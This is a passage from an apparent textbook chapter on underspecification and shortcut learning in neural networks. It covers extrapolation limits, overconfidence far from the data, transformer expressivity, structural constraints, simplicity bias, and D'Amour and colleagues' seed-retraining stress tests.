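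Data from the training range could hardly have told the researchers which inputs to supply. A certain ninth-degree polynomial, the start of the series expansion of sin(x), stays within 0.007 of sin(x) from −π to π, and reaches about 800 at 3π. Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit on how well any test can distinguish two such candidates. If their root-mean-square gap on the training range is ε, and there are n measurements with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, then for at least one of the candidates the test gives the right answer with a probability of at most

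Φ(√n ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. For the sine and the polynomial, ε is about 0.0015. With 100 measurements and σ = 0.2, the bound is under 52%, hardly better than tossing a coin. Enough data, or noiseless data, would separate these two. But however precise the data, there are always other candidates that lie closer together inside the range and diverge outside it.

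### Straight lines beyond the data

Many networks use *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for an input z. Such a network computes a function made of finitely many flat pieces, joined at their edges. If we move away from the origin in a fixed direction, we eventually enter a piece that extends to infinity, and from there the prediction changes at a constant rate.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that this happens almost as soon as the inputs leave the training data. They fitted straight lines to trained networks' predictions outside the data, and the lines always explained more than 99% of the variance. They also proved that the predictions converge to a straight line in every direction, but only for idealised two-layer networks with infinite width and infinitesimal training steps. A ReLU network trained on the parabola between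 0 and 1 might continue in a straight line from x = 1 with the curve's slope at that point, which is 2. It would then predict 5 at x = 3, where the true value is 9.

These networks can extrapolate correctly if the true function is linear, but the training data must vary in every direction. When Xu, Zhang and colleagues held one input constant throughout training, or restricted some inputs to one sign, the networks made much larger errors outside the training data, even on linear functions.

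More data from the same range does not improve extrapolation. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) fits ReLU networks of fixed width to x² between −3 and 3, and explains that additional points only reposition the linear pieces inside that range. Using a different unit changes how a network extrapolates, but the unit has to suit the problem. Xu, Zhang and colleagues found that networks of tanh units, which level off, extrapolated well on the tanh function but not on others. With units that square their input, a two-layer network extrapolated quadratics well but a four-layer network did not, because each extra layer raises the degree of the polynomial. *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025), a survey of networks that multiply features together, also reports that these networks can extrapolate to some non-linear functions.

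A designer who knows part of how to solve a problem can build that part into the network's structure. For example, an algorithm can find the shortest distance to a junction by adding each incoming road's length to the shortest distance to the junction where that road starts, then taking the minimum. If the network's structure takes the minimum, the learned part only has to add, which is a linear operation. Xu, Zhang and colleagues found that networks with suitable structure and training data predicted well on graphs with sizes and edge lengths absent from the training data. They say this success depends on encoding task-specific non-linearities, which requires domain knowledge or an extensive search.

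### A fixed list of labels

Most classifiers choose from a list of labels that the developer fixed before training. The network computes a score for each label, and a function called *softmax* turns the scores f₁, …, f_K into positive numbers that add up to 1:

confidence in label k = exp(f_k) / Σ_r exp(f_r)

An image classifier that must divide 100% confidence among ten labels cannot answer "none of these". Its top label always gets at least 10%, whatever the image shows. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained a network to sort photographs into ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then gave it pictures of house numbers. No label could be right, but the network's average confidence in its top label was 80%, compared with 95% on photographs of the ten classes.

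A common safeguard rejects any input on which the top confidence falls below a threshold. Hein and colleagues prove that this fails for ReLU networks on inputs far enough from the data. As an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, αx eventually enters an outermost piece and stays there. Each label's score then changes linearly with α, generally at a different rate, so the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing. If two labels have scores of 2α and α, the confidence in the first is 1/(1 + exp(−α)), which is 73% at α = 1 and 99.995% at α = 10. The theorem covers almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two labels have identical slopes in the same piece.

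Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem, which requires scaling an input indefinitely, does not apply directly to images. But Hein and colleagues still saw the effect in practice when they scaled up random noise until the photograph classifier was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. After they forced the pixels back into the valid range, the classifier was still over 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

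They also trained networks to be unsure about noise images and about the worst variations of those images that a search could find. This lowered average confidence on house numbers from 80% to 26% without reducing the classifier's accuracy on its own task. However, average confidence on photographs from a different set of 100 classes was still 76%. The theorem still held, with the median factor rising to 45.3.

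Hein and colleagues conclude that only a change of architecture can resolve the problem. In a radial basis function network, for example, each training point adds a bump to the scores that fades with distance, so all labels become about equally likely far from the data. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how cells respond to interventions, relies on a similar theorem. It transforms each input with a ReLU network, then estimates how densely the training data lie around the result. Under certain conditions, the model's evidence for its answer shrinks to zero far from the data. Both results concern inputs very far from the data, so they do not establish how a model behaves on an unfamiliar photograph that resembles the familiar ones.

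### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Large language models use an architecture called the *transformer*, which processes all the words of its input in parallel through a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that this restricts which problems a transformer can solve in a single pass. If its numerical precision grows only logarithmically with the length of the input, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that circuits of fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length. They expect similar limits for any architecture as easy to run in parallel. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond what is practical. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results for single passes point to the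 same class.

Suppose a text lists swaps among five cups and asks which cup ends up with the ball. A reader can follow the ball one swap at a time. A parallel machine can instead combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. The number of rounds grows with the length of the list, but a transformer's number of layers is fixed. Under a standard but unproven assumption in complexity theory, no parallel method avoids this growth, so no single transformer can solve the problem in one pass for lists of every length. A transformer with enough layers can still handle all lists up to some length, so a test on short lists would not reveal the limit.

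Written intermediate steps, or *chain of thought*, remove part of this limit. A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap can read it back, so each pass only has to process one more swap. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how the number of steps affects what a transformer can solve. If the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the length of the input, there are too few for problems such as deciding whether a route connects two points in a directed network. If it grows in proportion to the input, a transformer can imitate any machine with a fixed number of states, including one that tracks the ball under the cups. With polynomially many steps, it can solve some of the hardest problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, though running a large model that many times is probably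 impractical.

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) restates an earlier result that if a Turing machine (the standard theoretical computer) can solve a problem in r steps, some transformer can solve it using a chain of thought whose number of written steps is proportional to r. Developers can also run the same layers repeatedly or add blank positions for extra working space. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) finds that these methods add less power than chain of thought, under standard assumptions, but keep the work parallel.

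Like universal approximation theorems, the positive results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them or that a model which answers correctly has tracked the cups.

### Guarantees that come from the structure

Restricting the family can also be useful, because if every member has some property, the trained model has it too, regardless of the data and how well training went. A test can't establish this, because it covers only a finite number of inputs.

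Suppose a chemical plant needs an injury risk score that never falls when the gas reading rises, a property called *monotonicity*. A developer can guarantee this in a ReLU network by allowing only non-negative weights on every path from the gas reading to the score. A higher reading then cannot reduce the input to any unit on these paths, and a ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so the score cannot fall.

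Now suppose the plant's records contain equal numbers of cases at low, medium and high readings, with injury rates of 2%, 6% and 4%. The rate drops at high readings because an alarm sends the workers outside. A flexible model without the constraint would score a high reading as safer than a medium one. The monotone fit with the lowest squared error gives 2%, 5% and 5%.

The constraint rules out the most dangerous mistake, but 5% may still far understate the risk to workers who stay in the room. As with the asthma patients, the records do not contain the risk the plant's managers want to know. The guarantee applies only when the other inputs stay the same, so the score can fall if the gas and ventilation readings rise together. It also applies to the sensor reading rather than the gas itself, so the score may drop during a leak if the sensor fails and reports zero.

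A *Lipschitz constraint* limits how sensitive the model is to its inputs. With a constant L, any two inputs x and x′ satisfy

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

A developer can enforce it by limiting how much each layer stretches the distance between any two inputs, since the product of the layers' limits is a limit for the whole network. If a score can change by at most 0.1 per unit of gas reading, a sensor error of 2 units changes the score by at most 0.2, so a score of 0.75 cannot drop below an alarm threshold of 0.5.

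This also gives a bound on the error outside the data, if the developer assumes that the true risk changes by at most M per unit of distance. If the model's error at some training point is e, its error at a distance D from that point is at most e + (L + M)D. The bound gets weaker with distance, and the developer has to know M from elsewhere.

The last kind of guarantee is *built-in symmetry*, where the model must give the same answer before and after some change to the input, such as a shift of the image. In the experiment with stars and moons, a fully connected network learned to rely on location. Geirhos and colleagues write in a footnote that a convolutional network "would be prevented from taking this shortcut by design", but elsewhere in the paper they say only that convolutions make it harder for a model to use location.

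In general, whether a convolutional network is guaranteed to ignore location depends on the whole network. Suppose a filter outputs 1 where it finds a corner of a star and 0 everywhere else. If the last stage averages these outputs over the image, the result is the same wherever the corner is. If the last stage gives each position its own weight, as in many convolutional networks, the result can depend on where the corner is, so the network can learn location.

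Even with averaging, the symmetry may be only approximate. Many networks add a border of zeros around the image, and a filter that reacts to the border can reveal how close an object is to the edge. Many also keep only every second response to save computation, so shifting the image by one pixel changes which responses they keep. Geirhos and colleagues cite evidence that shifting an image by a few pixels can completely change a network's prediction. A developer who wants to rely on the symmetry has to check each of these parts.

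### When the built-in constraint is false

A constraint that does not hold in the real world makes the model family misspecified. Suppose a hospital requires that a risk score never fall as blood potassium rises, though both low and high levels are dangerous. If equally many patients have low, normal and high levels, with death rates of 10%, 2% and 10%, the best fit under this constraint is 6%, 6% and 10%. The score is too low for patients with low potassium and too high for those with normal levels, and more records will not correct either error.

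False Lipschitz and symmetry constraints cause similar errors. The parabola rises by 0.75 between x = 0.5 and x = 1, while a model with Lipschitz constant L = 1 can rise by at most 0.5, so it must be off by at least 0.125 at one of the two points. A digit reader that gives the same answer when an image is turned upside down cannot distinguish a 6 from a 9.

In these examples, the mistake causes poor performance on ordinary data. It is harder to notice when the constraint is false only outside the training range. Aguilar and colleagues rescored the network that had sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs, this time treating the ninth-degree polynomial as the true function. The network's error between π and 3π rose from 0.3% to 99.8%. The polynomial and the original target are nearly identical within the training range, so the network would have passed a same-distribution test in either case.

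A few measurements from just outside the range can reveal such a mistake. At x = 5, for example, the sine is −0.96 and the polynomial is 0.09. Aguilar and colleagues therefore recommend collecting data near the boundary, but developers can only do this where it is safe.

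## Theory: why training settles on shortcuts

When several rules fit the same data, a neural network's simplicity bias often determines which one it learns. This bias usually helps, but it can favour a shortcut.

### No free lunch

When the model family contained every labelling of the Princeton course's strings, the rules that fitted the five examples were evenly split over the label of each remaining string. If each of these rules is equally likely to be the true one, any label a learner gives to a new string has a 50% chance of being right.

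Wolpert proved the *no-free-lunch theorem* in 1996. Averaged over all problems with two labels, every learner has the same accuracy of 50% on unseen examples (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, 2023). With K labels, the expected error is (K − 1)/K, or 90% for ten labels (*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, 2011). A learner that beats guessing on some problems must therefore do worse than guessing on others.

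The no free lunch theorem gives every labelling equal weight, and almost all labellings have no pattern. Goldblum and colleagues measure pattern by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. They found that labels in real datasets are much more compressible than random labels, and that neural networks are also biased towards simple patterns. Even language models with random weights were more likely to generate simple sequences. Networks designed for photographs could learn from tables of airline delays rearranged into images. On this view, networks work on so many problems because their inductive bias towards simplicity suits real-world data.

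*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) points out that a simplicity bias only helps if the true rule is simple in a similar sense. This condition can hold for the training task but not for the intended problem, because a shortcut may be simpler than the intended rule. Goldblum and colleagues explicitly separate the problems they discuss from failures on shifted tests.

### Two features in a linear model

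Training can favour a shortcut even in a model with only two weights. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The *core feature*, which the developer wants the model to use, always matches the label and has strength b, so x₁ = by. The *incidental feature* has strength s and matches the label with probability a, so x₂ = sy when it matches and x₂ = −sy when it doesn't.

The model computes a score f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts the sign of f. Its loss on each example is ½(y − f)². Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the average loss:

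change in w₁ ∝ E[(y − f) x₁]

change in w₂ ∝ E[(y − f) x₂]

Both weights start at zero, so f is zero, and the first changes are proportional to

E[y x₁] = b

E[y x₂] = as − (1 − a)s = s(2a − 1)

The incidental weight therefore grows faster when s(2a − 1) exceeds b. With b = 1, s = 2 and a = 0.95, it grows at a rate of 1.8, compared with 1 for the other weight.

We multiply the weights by the features to get the model's score. After a first step of size η, the score times the label is η(b² + s²(2a − 1)) = 4.6η on examples where the features agree, and η(b² − s²(2a − 1)) = −2.6η where they disagree. A negative value means a wrong prediction, so the model gets the conflicting examples wrong at first whenever s²(2a − 1) exceeds b². The strengths appear squared because a stronger feature makes its weight grow faster and multiplies that weight in the score.

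In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) derive the same kind of condition for neural networks with cross-entropy loss. They assume a network so wide that its outputs change almost linearly with its weights during training (the *neural tangent kernel* regime). They also assume that the starting weights are symmetric around zero and that separate sets of weights process the two features. In the simplest version, each feature is equally strong in every example. They saw a similar pattern in an ordinary image network learning to classify birds. The network's response to the background grew much faster than its response to the bird.

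### What makes a shortcut last

The linear model stops relying on the shortcut if training continues. Zero loss requires bw₁ + sw₂ = 1 on the examples where the features agree and bw₁ − sw₂ = 1 on those where they disagree. The only solution is w₁ = 1/b and w₂ = 0, which is the core rule. With the numbers above and a step size of 0.01, training goes as follows.

| Steps | Core weight | Incidental weight | Score × label, features agree | Score × label, features disagree |
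|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.87 | −0.42 |
| 300 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 3,000 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

By step 50 the average squared error has fallen by 88%, and the model is right on 95% of examples. It gets the conflicting examples right only after about 295 steps. A developer who stops training early, as many do to save computation or avoid overfitting, could end up with a model that makes the same predictions as one that uses only the incidental feature.

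The shortcut also lasts longer when conflicting examples are rarer. If they make up one in 1,000 examples instead of one in 20, the model takes about 14,700 steps to get them right. At that rate, a random sample of 100 examples has a 90% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the problem is underspecified, and training ends at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4. These weights get conflicting examples wrong, with a score times label of −0.6, but they fit every training example exactly, so more training on the same examples will not change them.

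A noisy core feature can make the shortcut permanent, even with plenty of conflicting examples. Suppose the core feature matches the label only 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the incidental feature's errors. The weights with the lowest loss then give the core feature a contribution of 0.32 to the score and the incidental feature 0.67, so the model follows the incidental feature whenever they disagree. This is the best rule for these data because the incidental feature is right more often. As with the surgical ink on the skin lesions, the training task causes the problem, and a better training procedure would not correct it.

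Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that scatter in the data can have a similar effect. They analyse linear networks trained with squared loss on Gaussian clusters. If the cluster centres are perpendicular to one another and at distance 1 from the origin, the final weight for a cluster's direction has size π/(v + π), where π is the cluster's share of the data and v is the average variance within clusters. With v = 0.1, a cluster with 47.5% of the data gets a weight of 0.83, while one with 2.5% gets 0.20. If the clusters had no scatter, both weights would be 1.

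Other researchers have blamed lasting shortcuts on *max-margin bias*, the tendency of training to favour rules that separate the classes by a wide gap. Lim and colleagues show that shortcuts can persist even when developers limit that gap, so this bias cannot be the only cause.

### Predictive features and available features

In the linear example, *a* determines how reliable the incidental feature is, and *s* determines how strongly it appears in the input. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call these properties *predictivity* (how often a feature indicates the right label) and *availability* (how easily a model can extract it).

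Researchers tested predictivity and availability separately on artificial data. Each example had 100 inputs, which encoded one core feature with a predictivity of 90% and one less predictive shortcut feature. The researchers amplified the shortcut to make it more available, then compared a network's reliance on it with that of the statistically best classifier, since even that classifier makes some use of a correlated feature.

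With enough amplification, networks could rely more on the shortcut than on the more predictive core feature. The bias was larger in deeper networks, and larger in networks with ReLU or tanh units than in linear ones. The result for linear networks fits the derivation above, in which s affects how fast the weights grow but not the predictions at the end of training. An image network was also biased towards the colour of a large circle over that of a smaller square, even when the square's colour predicted the label better.

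Hermann and colleagues also prove that a two-layer ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

amplification × μ

where μ increases with predictivity. It is 1.28 for a predictivity of 90% and 1.04 for 85%. Taken at face value, the formula implies that the 85% feature dominates once its amplification is more than 1.24 times that of the 90% feature. If two features are equally predictive, the more available one always dominates. In a linear network the corresponding sensitivities are equal.

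The proof assumes a very wide network in the neural tangent kernel regime and tightly clustered data, and it replaces part of the ReLU formula with a quadratic approximation. The difference between the two sensitivities appears only in the ninth derivative, so the theorem shows the direction of the bias but little about its size. Hermann and colleagues call shortcut bias an inevitable consequence of non-linear architectures, a broader claim than they prove. Their experiments are better evidence than the theorem that the bias can be large.

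### When the core rule combines several inputs

Often the core rule is harder to learn because the label can't be predicted from any single input. A standard example is *exclusive or* (XOR), where the label is +1 if two inputs differ and −1 if they are the same, so knowing only one input doesn't help predict the label.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, add a third input that usually matches the label and fill the remaining inputs with noise. They analyse a two-layer ReLU network that learns by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which estimates each step from a random batch of examples. Their proof does not replace the network with a linear approximation, as the work in the neural tangent kernel regime does.

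Early in training, the weights on the third input grow exponentially, because that input correlates with the label on its own. The weights for XOR also grow, but their initial gradients are much smaller. Soon the network uses the third input to classify nearly all examples correctly and with confidence. Those examples then produce very small gradients, so the XOR weights almost stop growing.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that as the number of inputs d grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut matches the label and 0% where it conflicts. This happens with about as many examples as the network would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut. The theorem requires small starting weights, large batches and, most importantly, a share of conflicting examples that shrinks faster than 1/log d.

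If the share λ of conflicting examples stays fixed, the network may still learn XOR. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough λ, the weights on the shortcut grew and then shrank, after which some units learned XOR while others kept the shortcut. For this case LaBonte and Muthukumar offer only an idealised calculation for a single unit, in which the XOR weight grows at the rate

2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ)

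The rate is 0.28 if 5% of examples conflict and 0.014 if 0.1% do. As in the linear model, recovery takes much longer when conflicting examples are rare.

### How more data changes the preferred rule

Adding data can lead to a different rule even if the proportion of conflicting examples stays the same. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this by treating learning as compression. Suppose we want to send the labels of N examples to someone who already has the inputs. We can send a rule, followed by whatever information the receiver needs to correct its predictions. The expected length of the message is

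bits to describe the rule + N × (the rule's average log loss in bits)

A learner that minimises this total will choose a simple, rough rule when N is small and a more accurate, more complex one when N is large. Suppose it has three candidates: a shortcut, the core rule, and a complicated rule that also uses faint marks showing which hospital produced each scan. With the invented numbers below, the learner's choice changes twice as N grows.

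| Rule | Bits to describe it | Accuracy | Bits per label | Best choice when N is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100 | 95% | 0.286 | below about 6,200 |
| Core rule | 1,000 | 98% | 0.141 | about 6,200 to 148,000 |
| Core rule plus hospital marks | 10,000 | 99% | 0.081 | above about 148,000 |

With more training data, the model first stops using the shortcut, but with more data still, the hospital marks become worth learning, and these may mislead it at a new hospital. In the middle range, limiting the data keeps the model using the core rule.

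Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. The label depended on whether the digit was below 5, colour was a simple shortcut, and small watermarks were a complex cue. They trained networks on datasets of different sizes and recorded when the networks switched from one feature to another. Across the settings they tried, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

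This is good evidence for the trade-off, but it leaves part of the simplicity bias unexplained. The researchers estimated each rule's description length by scrambling the other features and measuring how quickly a network learned the relevant one. They therefore found by measurement, rather than from the theory, that colour is easy for a network to learn. The method also requires the developer to know the competing features in advance. It assumes that each candidate rule uses separate features, whereas the networks in the experiment moved gradually from one rule to another.

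### Does the bias come from gradient descent or the architecture?

Researchers disagree about where simplicity bias comes from. If gradient descent causes it, a different training procedure might remove it, but if it comes from the architecture, developers may have to change the network itself.

The linear example supports the first explanation, since the core rule has the lowest loss and the model relies on the shortcut only until training reaches that minimum. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested networks on data where simple and complex features predicted the label equally well. Scrambling the simplest feature reduced the AUC to about 0.5, which is chance, while scrambling all the complex features left it at 1.00. The result held across several architectures and optimisers. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai and Jin, 2025) describes work by Kalimeris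 and colleagues, who found that a linear classifier can explain much of what a network does early in training.

Studies of untrained networks support the second explanation. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) proves that the outputs of such networks tend to stay the same even when many inputs change. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves a related bias for a single unit with random weights. According to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), ReLU networks with random weights are exponentially more likely to compute simple functions of binary inputs than complex ones. This bias disappears with some unusual activation functions and settings. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that a wider range of common architectures are biased towards slowly varying functions, independently of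 gradient descent.

Lai and Jin also cite two experiments that cast doubt on the role of SGD. Geiping and colleagues computed each step from the full dataset instead of random batches, and an image classifier still reached 95.67% accuracy, about the same as with SGD. However, the network still learned by gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues posed a stronger challenge by matching SGD's test accuracy with methods that use no gradients. But as Lai and Jin describe them, neither experiment tested whether the networks relied on shortcuts.

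The two explanations are compatible. An architecture can make more of the possible weight settings produce simple functions, while gradient descent reaches some of those functions sooner. The studies of random networks show that the first effect exists before training, but they don't show how much it contributes to the shortcuts a trained network uses.

### When a shortcut helps

In the XOR proof, a strong shortcut prevents the network from learning the core rule. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found that a strong shortcut can also help a network learn the core rule. They trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five whole numbers was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. They tested the models on examples where the shortcut always gave the wrong answer, and counted a run as successful if it reached 100% accuracy at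 any check during training.

| Training examples where the shortcut is right | Successful runs, one layer and one attention head | Successful runs, two layers and two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

Each percentage comes from 30 runs. At 50%, the shortcut carries no information, yet the larger model never learned the core rule. At 90%, the larger model first learned the shortcut and then, in most runs, the core rule.

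Chou and Hoang suggest that this happens through *shortcut saturation*. Once the model has learned the shortcut, the examples that agree with it have almost no loss and produce very small gradients. The model still gets the conflicting examples wrong, so they produce large gradients. If 90% of examples agree with the shortcut, then by a simple count the conflicting examples should contribute at least nine times as much gradient as the rest. In the two-layer, two-head models, they contributed about 17 times as much by the end of training. A model with enough capacity may learn the core rule from these gradients, while a smaller one remains stuck on the shortcut.

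The XOR theorem is consistent with this because it applies only when conflicting examples become vanishingly rare, and here they made up at least 10% of the data. Chou and Hoang based their explanation on correlations and did not test it by intervening on the gradients. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of the 30 larger models reached 100% when the shortcut was right 90% of the time, but 15 of them later fell back to near-shortcut performance.

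The results also depended on the task. With numbers below 11 instead of below 20, the larger model learned the core rule in all ten runs even at 50%. In a version with three labels instead of two, a one-layer model did better than every two-layer model. Chou and Hoang did not test the standard methods for rebalancing data, so their results do not justify leaving a shortcut in a dataset.

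## Experiments: training the same pipeline again

In Chou and Hoang's experiment, transformers with the same design and the same mix of training examples learned the core rule in some runs and kept the shortcut in others. A developer who trains a model once sees only one outcome. Training it again can show which behaviours the data and procedure determine and which depend on chance.

D'Amour and colleagues made this into a systematic test. They take a *pipeline*, meaning the data, model family and training procedure together, and run it several times. They change only choices that nobody expects to matter, usually the *random seed*, a number that determines the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. After confirming that the models score almost equally on a same-distribution test, they compare them on *stress tests*, which check behaviour that the application needs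 but the ordinary test does not measure. They use three kinds:

- A *stratified* test divides the ordinary test data into groups, such as patients' skin types, and scores each group separately.
- A *shifted* test changes the conditions, for instance by using photographs from a new camera.
- A *contrastive* test alters individual examples, for instance by replacing "man" with "woman" in a sentence, and checks how the model's answer changes.

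The sign of underspecification is a wide spread in stress-test scores between models. A poor average score is not enough by itself, since every model might fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues also check whether the ordinary scores predict the stress-test scores, and whether the spread is larger than noise in a finite test set would produce.

### A correct model with the wrong forecast

Their simplest example involves no neural network, and its model family contains the truth. In a standard epidemic model, S of a population of N people are still susceptible and I are infected. Each infected person would infect β others a day if everyone were susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average:

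dS/dt = −β S I / N

dI/dt = β S I / N − I / D

Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D a day. Case counts from this period determine only that difference, not β or D separately. Suppose a city of a million people starts with 10 infections.

| | β = 0.2, D = 10 | β = 0.6, D = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth rate per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
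| People infected on day 30 | about 200 | about 200 |
| Share of the city infected at the peak | 15.3% | 1.5% |
| People infected at the peak | about 153,000 | about 15,000 |

Infections peak when S/N has fallen to 1/(βD), because each infected person then infects one other on average. This happens when half the city is still susceptible in the first case, and 83% in the second. From the equations, the infected share at the peak is

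1 − (1 + ln βD) / (βD)

A hospital planner with a month of perfect data could therefore make a forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early infections by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D. Outside knowledge can resolve this ambiguity. If doctors know that patients stay infectious for about 10 days, a growth rate of 0.1 implies that β is 0.2.

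### Fifty image networks

To test a realistic pipeline, D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. They also took a larger network, BiT, that had been trained on 300 million other images, and fine-tuned it 30 times from the same weights. (*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller dataset.) They stress-tested the models on distorted copies of the ordinary test images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

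| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy | ResNet-50: standard deviation, in points | BiT: mean accuracy | BiT: standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.11 | 86.2% | 0.09 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

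The ResNet-50 copies varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Noise cannot explain this, because independent random errors on 50,000 test images would give a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. The effect was much weaker for brightness and ObjectNet, so the seed matters far more for some shifts than for others.

BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test, but its accuracy still varied between copies, and on the contrast test it varied more than ResNet-50's. A developer could not have picked out the robust copies in advance, because accuracy on ordinary images had little relation to accuracy on distorted ones, and copies that coped well with one distortion did not reliably cope with another.

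### Medical images, genes and language

D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in medical pipelines, with stronger evidence for some than for others. They fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease and tested them on photographs from a type of camera not in the training data. The networks' AUCs varied more on the new camera type than on the standard test, and the new camera type's smaller test set (287 photographs against 3,712) could not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the networks gave similarly reliable probabilities on the four familiar camera types, but their reliability differed markedly on the new one.

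The skin result is weaker. Ten networks for recognising skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall, but sampling noise could account for most of this. Only one of the four skin types tested had a p-value below 0.05, and that value was 0.03. If there were no real differences, four independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. A later summary, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), describes both pipelines as research precursors to medical products, which developers had validated only on randomly held-out data.

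Linear models can be underspecified too. A *polygenic risk score* predicts a trait by adding up the estimated effects of many genetic variants. Some variants occur together so often that one can stand in for another, so analysts group them into clusters and keep one variant from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection of variants from these clusters. The scores performed about equally well on British participants in a large health database, but their performance varied much more on participants classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. Choosing the best score for British participants therefore barely helped to find a good one for the others.

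The language experiment varied the seed at two stages. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT from scratch five times (*pretraining*) and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The stress test measured how closely a model's tendency to link "she" or "he" with an occupation followed the actual share of women in that job. This correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. Models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar correlations, so some of the differences arose before fine-tuning.

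### Does the task require the shortcut?

The network that relied on surgical ink failed for a different reason, which is that it needed the shortcut to get the best possible score on a test drawn from the same distribution as its training data. D'Amour and colleagues call this a *structural* failure. To correct it, a developer needs different data or a different training task.

When the problem is underspecified, some model with the desired behaviour scores as well as any other, so the developer can require that behaviour without losing accuracy. The accuracy of the pronoun models, for example, was almost unrelated to their reliance on gender (rank correlation 0.08), so a model could be accurate without a strong gender association.

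D'Amour and colleagues also studied 15 networks that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. Doctors order extra blood tests for patients who worry them, so the time and type of a test can reveal a patient's risk regardless of the result. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed tests irrelevant to the diagnosis, the networks did worse, and some lost much more accuracy than others. Two networks that differed only in seed mostly changed their decisions about different patients or at different moments. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained without the time stamps did as well on the ordinary test data, which suggests that the task did not require this shortcut.

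### Equally good models that disagree about the same patient

Statisticians had noticed long before that many models can fit equally well. Leo Breiman called this the *Rashomon effect*, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) defines a *Rashomon set* as all the models in a family whose risk is within a small margin ε of the best:

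R(model) ≤ R(best in family) + ε

For some simple model families, including decision trees, researchers can now list or represent the whole set of models that fit the data about equally well, according to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). For neural networks, they have to sample this set, and retraining is one way to do so.

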